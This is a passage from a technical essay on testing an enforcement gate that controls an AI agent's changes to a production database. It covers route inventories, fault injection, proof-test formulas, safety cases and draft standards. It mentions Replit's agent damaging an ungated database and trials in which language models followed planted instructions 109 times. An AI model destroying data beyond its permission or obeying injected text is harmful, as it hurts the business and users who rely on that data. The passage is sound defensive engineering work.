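| OpenAI's test machines | Connect to an outside server | refused, so the unknown flaw goes unnoticed |
| Limits on Claude's web tool | Request a forbidden page directly | probably refused, so the link-shortening route goes unnoticed |

A tester can safely submit a forbidden program to Kubernetes using a server-side dry run, which sends the request through admission control without storing the change. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server rejects the program even when the webhook is down, so a refusal alone doesn't show that the webhook works. The tester must also read the reason for any refusal and, as with hooks, submit an allowed program that should pass.

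Testing the commit guard requires making the attempt in every environment from which people or agents commit. A daily test using the everyday copy of Python would have passed throughout and missed the failure. Anthropic would likewise have missed the open connection by testing only its own machines, because the connection was in its partner's environment. The attempt has to start from a machine set up exactly like those in the evaluation, and the outside server's log should show whether the attempt arrived.

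A forbidden change that deliberately crashed a finished page would have been a more useful test of Meiklejohn's gate. If the gate had accepted it, that would have shown that the permit proved too little. A timed practice rollback would have exposed the ten-minute delay before the concert, and an ordinary valid push would have revealed the lockout.

A predefined test attempt would have found OpenAI's unknown flaw only by luck. Catching it required monitoring the package service's outgoing connections and having people stop the tests when they saw an unexpected one. OpenAI had a chance to do so after the late-May observations.

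A daily schedule can also miss an entire run. Anthropic's seven affected runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so one of the shorter runs could start and finish between two daily attempts. Making the attempt on the test machine itself before each evaluation would prevent this, unless the network settings changed during the run.

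## A test programme for one agent gate

Suppose the shop wants an agent to repair faulty records in its production database, which holds the live data on orders, customers and refunds. The agent writes each change as a statement in SQL, the standard database language, and sends it to an enforcement point. Only the enforcement point has the password to an account that can change data. A decision point on another machine checks the statement against the shop's policy. The policy allows the agent to correct up to 100 orders at a time under an open repair ticket, but never to delete a customer or remove a table.

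Replit's agent had no such gate in front of the database it damaged. The shop needs evidence on coverage, refusal, degradation and rules before it relies on this gate to fail closed.

### Every route to the data

The shop starts its inventory of action paths at the database, which can list every account with permission to change data. For each account, the shop finds out which programs and people have the password. It also uses guardscope's families of paths to look for less obvious routes, such as jobs that run later. A tester with the agent's own access then tries to change a marked test row by each route.

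| Route | Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Through the gate | Make a permitted change | The row changes |
| Direct connection from the agent's machine | Make the same change | The database rejects the login |
| Build pipeline | Submit code that alters the test table | The pipeline waits for a person |
| Scheduled job in the database | Create a job that deletes the row tonight | The gate refuses |
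| Stored procedure, a program kept in the database | Call one that deletes the row | The gate refuses |
| Hosting company's control panel | Restore an old backup | The panel rejects the login |

If an attempt succeeds when it should fail, the shop should remove the agent's access to that route if possible, rather than add a check that could itself break.

The shop also needs a record of changes that does not depend on the gate. The database can copy its log of completed changes to a machine that neither the agent nor the gate can alter. Every night, a program checks that each change made by the agent or through the gate's account has a matching permit. A change without a permit means that something bypassed the gate or that the gate failed open.

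The tool's reply cannot replace this record. In one fault that He and colleagues injected, a booking tool reported success although the stored reservation had not changed. They accept a later observation as evidence against such a report only if it comes from an equally authoritative source, concerns the same record in the relevant state, and is independent of the fault. A tester who reads a backup copy that runs a minute behind may see an intact row that the live database no longer contains.

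### A fault list with expected results

During each fault, the tester sends one forbidden statement and one permitted statement, then repeats both just after recovery. The forbidden statement must never change a row. The table gives the expected result for the permitted statement.

| Part | Faults to inject | Permitted statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | Crash, freeze, slow reply, error code, malformed reply | Refused |
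| Network between the two parts | Cut, silent connection, expired login | Refused |
| Policy store | Offline | Runs until the stored policy reaches its age limit, then refused |
| Ticket system | Offline, empty reply | Refused |
| Store for decision records | Full, frozen | Refused |
| Clock | Jumps back a day | Refused if the ticket has expired |
| Enforcement point | Crash after the permit arrives | Runs once or not at all |
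| Whole gate | Far more requests than it can handle | Refused or delayed |

Freezes need their own tests because time limits that work in a crash can fail in a freeze. When Shaw froze Oathpost's database, the frozen process could not enforce its own time limits. Requests piled up until the decision point reached its limit of 64 and refused the rest. A time limit on the waiting side would have dealt with this sooner. Shaw also suggests sending the caller's deadline with each request, so the decision point can refuse when it is too late to answer, but has not tested this.

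Twenty faults make 190 pairs, which is a lot to test. The tester could reduce the number by borrowing a rule from the German procedure for relay circuits, which adds a second fault only when the first would stay hidden. If alarms promptly reveal 16 of the 20 faults, the tester can skip pairs made up only of those 16 and run the remaining 70.

### Restarts, old policies and old approvals

The tester restarts each part of the gate with the policy missing, empty, out of date or reduced to three of its twelve rules. The gate must refuse every statement until it has the complete, current policy.

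To test for stale rules, the shop lowers the limit from 100 orders to 20 at noon. The tester sends a 50-order change to a test table every second and notes when the last one goes through. The shop must decide beforehand how long a delay to accept, perhaps ten seconds. The tester should also run the test with the policy store disconnected, to check that the gate stops using its stored copy when that time is up.

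Approvals can also become outdated. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a "runtime assurance contract", a set of rules for what an agent may do as the evidence changes. Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the action runs only if every check passes. An approval applies to particular versions of the policy, software, input and proposed output, and it lapses if any of them changes before the action.

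Zabolotnii checked these rules on 18 short sequences of events, each with an expected outcome.

| Version of the rules | Sequences with the expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Full contract | 18 |
| Assumes that a reviewer is always available | 16 |
| Keeps old approvals after a change | 13 |
| Looks only at the current state of each check | 12 |

Zabolotnii wrote both the rules and the expected outcomes, so the perfect score only shows that the two are consistent. The failures of the weaker versions are more useful because they suggest cases for the shop to test. After a person approves a change to 80 orders, the tester alters one value in the statement and sends it. The gate must ask for approval again. It must do the same if the policy has changed since the approval. If no reviewer is available to approve a change, the change has to wait, but an approval already given is not withdrawn just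 because the reviewer has left.

### Forbidden cases from an outsider

People who build a gate tend to test for the mistakes they had in mind while building it. Zabolotnii's gate for coding agents at first let through 7 of the 87 violations in Zabolotnii's own test set, and none after a repair. OpenAI's Codex then wrote another 79 violations from the published policy without seeing the gate, and the gate let 35 through. Some of these involved dummy passwords or things the checks weren't meant to cover. With those excluded, the gate missed 16 of 62 (26%), including passwords split across several lines.

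The shop should therefore give its written policy to somebody who has not seen the gate, and ask that person to write statements that the policy forbids. A language model from another company can draft more. A person who knows the policy must confirm the expected answer for each statement.

Each case should break only one rule, because a gate that adds up risk scores can allow an action that has a single serious danger. Zabolotnii uses an example from a vendor's documentation in which three risks are weighted 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the threshold for blocking is 0.6. If only the first risk is present, the total is 0.45 even when that risk is certain, so the action runs. With these settings, the gate allowed 56 of 63 actions that it should have blocked. For yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, Zabolotnii proves that adding scores gives the same decisions as refusing on any one signal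 exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. Lowering the threshold does not help with a danger that no check detects.

### Breaking the gate on purpose

The shop next deliberately breaks a copy of the system in several ways and reruns the tests. Each break is a positive control, so it must make at least one test fail.

| Sabotage | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
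| The enforcement point releases a statement after a timeout | Frozen decision point |
| The policy permits everything | Forbidden cases |
| The gate never updates its policy | Stale-policy test |
| A script changes data through the gate's account without asking the gate | Nightly comparison with permits |
| The database stops copying its log | Permitted change, which now leaves no entry |
| The fault injector does nothing | Permitted statement, which now runs where the tester expects a refusal |

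Mutants of the gate's code extend the sabotage to smaller errors that nobody thought to plant.

### How often to try a forbidden action

The gate can stop working unnoticed after passing all these tests, so the shop keeps a small table in the live database with two rows of no value. Every few minutes, a test program uses the agent's route to ask to delete the first row, which the policy forbids, and to change the second, which the policy allows. The program then reads both rows directly. If the first row is gone, the program immediately locks the gate's database account. If the second row has not changed, the program does not count the deletion attempt as refused.

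IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a formula for choosing the interval. Let λ be the rate of silent failures per hour and T the number of hours between tests. At t hours after a test, the chance that the gate is dead is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt while that number is small. It rises from zero to λT and then drops back at the next test, so its average is half the peak:

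```
average probability that the gate is dead when needed ≈ λ × T ÷ 2
```

Suppose the gate fails silently once in 1,000 hours, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Time between tests | Formula | Exact average |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 36% | 29% |
| 1 week | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 1 day | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 5 minutes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*. But software is more likely to break just after an update, so the shop should also test after every update.

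*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists other conditions for periodic tests, which engineers call proof tests, including that the repair time must be short compared with the test interval. If locking the account took half an hour after a failed test, the gate would be dead for another 0.05% of the time, twelve times the figure for testing every five minutes, so the test program should lock the account itself.

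Demands on the gate must also be much rarer than the tests. A demand here is a forbidden attempt by the agent, because a failed gate does no harm until the agent tries something forbidden. If the agent made ten such attempts an hour at random times and the gate were tested every five minutes, about a third of silent failures would let at least one attempt through before the next test. One attempt a week is rare enough for the calculation to hold, but the edition of the standard that HSE cites restricts the formula to functions needed no more than once a year.

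The assumption most likely to mislead the shop is that each test finds every silent failure. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this assumption overly optimistic for many industrial applications. HSE gives the example of a safety valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, which has an average failure probability of 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect the faults behind 0.009 of those 0.016 failures a year, reduces the probability to 1.5%. Even constant partial tests could not bring it below 1.4%.

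The two-row test also misses some failures. Suppose a tenth of the gate's silent failures leave the test table protected but expose the customer table, and only a monthly run of the full test suite finds them. Those failures alone give 0.0001 × 720 ÷ 2, or 3.6%, more than 800 times the five-minute figure. Running the full suite every night would cut this to 0.12%.

The formula also leaves out wrong answers from a gate that is working. In *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd*, a chapter of Ladkin's *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto* (2017), Ladkin separates software that is unavailable from software that runs and gives a wrong result. The standard's average covers only the time when the software is unavailable. If u is the chance that the gate is dead and p the chance that a working gate approves a forbidden statement, the total is:

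```
u + (1 − u) × p
```

If 300 independent forbidden cases, representative of what the agent might attempt, all pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that p is below 1%. With five-minute tests, u is 0.004%, so nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about wrong answers. More frequent tests would add very little, so the shop should spend the effort on better cases.

For the same reason, the 0.004% does not make the gate a SIL 4 system, although it falls within the standard's numerical range for that level (reproduced in Ladkin's *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*). The standard treats every software failure as systematic, meaning that it results from a design mistake. As under EN 50129, a low failure rate alone is not enough to qualify for the level.

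### A two-page safety case

The results fit into a short safety case, much simpler than the one EN 50129 requires. It begins with the exact versions of the agent harness, gate, policy and database, and the list of accounts. The claim follows: "In this configuration, the agent cannot change production data without a valid permit, except by the listed emergency actions." A table then gives the evidence, here with illustrative figures.

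| Condition | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Attempts by 14 routes; 90 nightly comparisons without an unexplained change | A route that nobody listed and nobody has used |
| Refusal | 300 varied faults, no forbidden change; all sabotage detected | Kinds of fault outside the list |
| Degradation | 40 restarts; old policy in use for at most 8 seconds; live attempts every 5 minutes | Failures that spare the test table |
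| Rules | 300 cases, half from an outsider | Mistakes in the written policy itself |

The case should also name the person who accepts the remaining risk, probably whoever is responsible for the database.

Someone who did not build the gate should assess the case. On the Cambrian line, several organisations reviewed documents, but none had instructions to question the requirements for the server that failed. The shop's assessor therefore needs explicit authority to question the policy, choose extra faults and watch the tests run, and must be free to leave an objection open past the launch date. A small shop could ask an engineer from another team, while a bank would probably need an outside firm.

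Any change to the listed configuration voids the case until the shop has repeated the relevant tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool, password or database account | Inventory and attempts by every route |
| New harness or gate version | Everything except the outsider's review of the policy |
| New policy | Forbidden cases, restarts, stale-policy test |
| New operating system or database version | Faults, restarts and the record of effects |
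| New language model | Attempts by every route, and forbidden cases |
| Nearby work by engineers | Inventory |

The last row is there because of Clapham Junction. The shop can enforce the other rows by treating the safety case like one of Zabolotnii's approvals. The enforcement point compares the running versions with those in the case and refuses changes if the versions differ.

### What laws and draft standards ask for

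Current laws on AI incidents do not require such evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful AI models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Neither law would apply to the shop, which only uses a model. Even at a developer, the loss of an order database would not normally count under California's definition, which centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

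The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Logs can support a safety case, but keeping them does not make a gate deny requests. Shaw notes that a 2026 amendment postponed the logging duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

Drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, set more specific requirements. *An Enforcement-Point Profile for Authorization Receipts* (2026) requires enforcement points to fail closed when they are uncertain and to issue a receipt for every decision. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) requires signed records of refusals as well as permits. Each record must state whether the component that made the decision also enforces it. If that component does not enforce the decision,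 a record of a refusal does not show that the action never happened.

B also proposes a way to show that a permit came before the action. The decision point creates an unpredictable, single-use code, and the action cannot proceed without it. The code must expire, or an old permit would still pass the check. The shop's database could require a code for each change. *EP Architecture* (2026), another IETF draft, adds that a record of a used permission is not evidence that the action took effect, so the shop would still need the database's log.

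This work is at an early stage. The IETF's page for *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists the working group as still forming, and Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) offer an individual draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, as a possible framework. Individual drafts carry no IETF endorsement, and they do not all agree. Shaw cites one under which observe-only hooks should generally fail open.

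### When stopping does damage

A train can usually stop safely where it is, but a half-finished task may not be safe to abandon. Suppose an agent is moving 100 orders to a new warehouse, and the decision point crashes after the agent has removed 40 of them from the old warehouse's list but before it has added them to the new one. If the gate then refuses every action, nobody ships those 40 orders. Zabolotnii warns that failing closed can delay medical care or deny people a service.

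If both lists are in one database, the agent can move the orders in a single transaction, which the database either completes or undoes entirely. If the lists are in separate systems, the shop needs a pre-authorised emergency action, such as returning the 40 orders to the old list. The enforcement point stores this action locally so that it can run while the decision point is down. The agent can trigger the action but cannot choose its details, and each authorisation expires after one use. Because the action runs without a verdict on that call, the safety case has to list it as an exception.

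An attacker could crash the decision point to trigger an emergency action, so the list should contain only actions that would be acceptable at the worst possible moment. It would also be sensible to exclude irreversible actions, which a draft protocol submitted to the IETF forbids agents to carry out autonomously. Each emergency action needs its own tests, because exceptional procedures can fail too. Railways need exceptional train movements when equipment fails, and the derailment near Bletchley happened during one.

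Blocking unsafe actions before they start may not be enough, because conditions can change while a permitted action is under way. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, conditions changed after a robot had started a permitted task. Without their governance layer, the robot always continued unsafely, and with the layer it did so in 22.2% of cases. The layer's recovery procedures succeeded 90.7% of the time. These results support planning for recovery, although recovery can also fail.

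### Faults that choose their moment

Unlike a rodent that gnaws through a signal cable, an attacker can deliberately look for an input that the gate mishandles, such as the unusual values that bypassed Oathpost's policy check in the pre-tool hook, or wait for an outage. The formula for periodic tests then understates the risk, because the attempts no longer come at random times.

Railway methods do not solve this problem, so the programme also needs security tests. Testers who are free to adapt their methods should try to get a forbidden change through, including while the decision point is down. The live attempts should come at irregular times and look like ordinary requests, so that an attacker cannot work around them.

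The design can also reduce what an attacker gains by misleading the agent. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), an operator signs a robot's permitted task, and a gate compares every action with the signed version. In 240 attack trials, the language models followed a planted instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The evaluation is preliminary, and the rejections follow largely from the design. For the database agent, a signed ticket could name the table and the orders, so text hidden in a customer's complaint could not widen the permission.

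Cryptographic proofs can show that forging such a ticket is infeasible under stated assumptions. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that those proofs do not cover software bugs or mistaken readings of the surroundings, which need to be measured. An attacker can also exploit the gate's refusals, for example by sending false warnings that keep a robot stopped. The shop should therefore limit how many requests one agent can send and keep a separate route for urgent repairs by people.

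### Software that changes every week

A relay design can stay in service for decades, while an agent harness may change every week. If the gate runs for 3,000 hours without a silent failure, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate of silent failures is below one in 1,000 hours. That run would take 125 days, or about 18 weekly releases, so no single release would be in service long enough to establish that rate.

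Automation solves part of this, because a run of 300 faults takes about six hours and the shop can test each release overnight before installing it. The shop can also keep the gate's code separate from the harness and update it less often. It would still retest the connection between them whenever the harness changes, but most of its evidence about the gate would come from tests of code that had not changed.

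The assessor's review of the requirements is harder to automate. If the policy or the gate's design changes every week, a careful assessor can't keep up, and the organisation has to slow those changes or give up the claim.

### Tools that do not need all this

The full programme would cost far more than any damage a text-formatting tool could do. In a draft called *Assurance Governor*, Zagarella (2026) argues that riskier actions should require more assurance. The shop can sort its tools by the worst effect of a wrong action and whether anybody could undo it. A spelling checker can fail open. A tool that drafts emails for a person to send might need only one forbidden and one permitted attempt after each update.

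Tools have to be sorted by what they can access, whatever their intended purpose. A report generator whose password lets it change the database needs the full test programme or, preferably, a read-only password instead.
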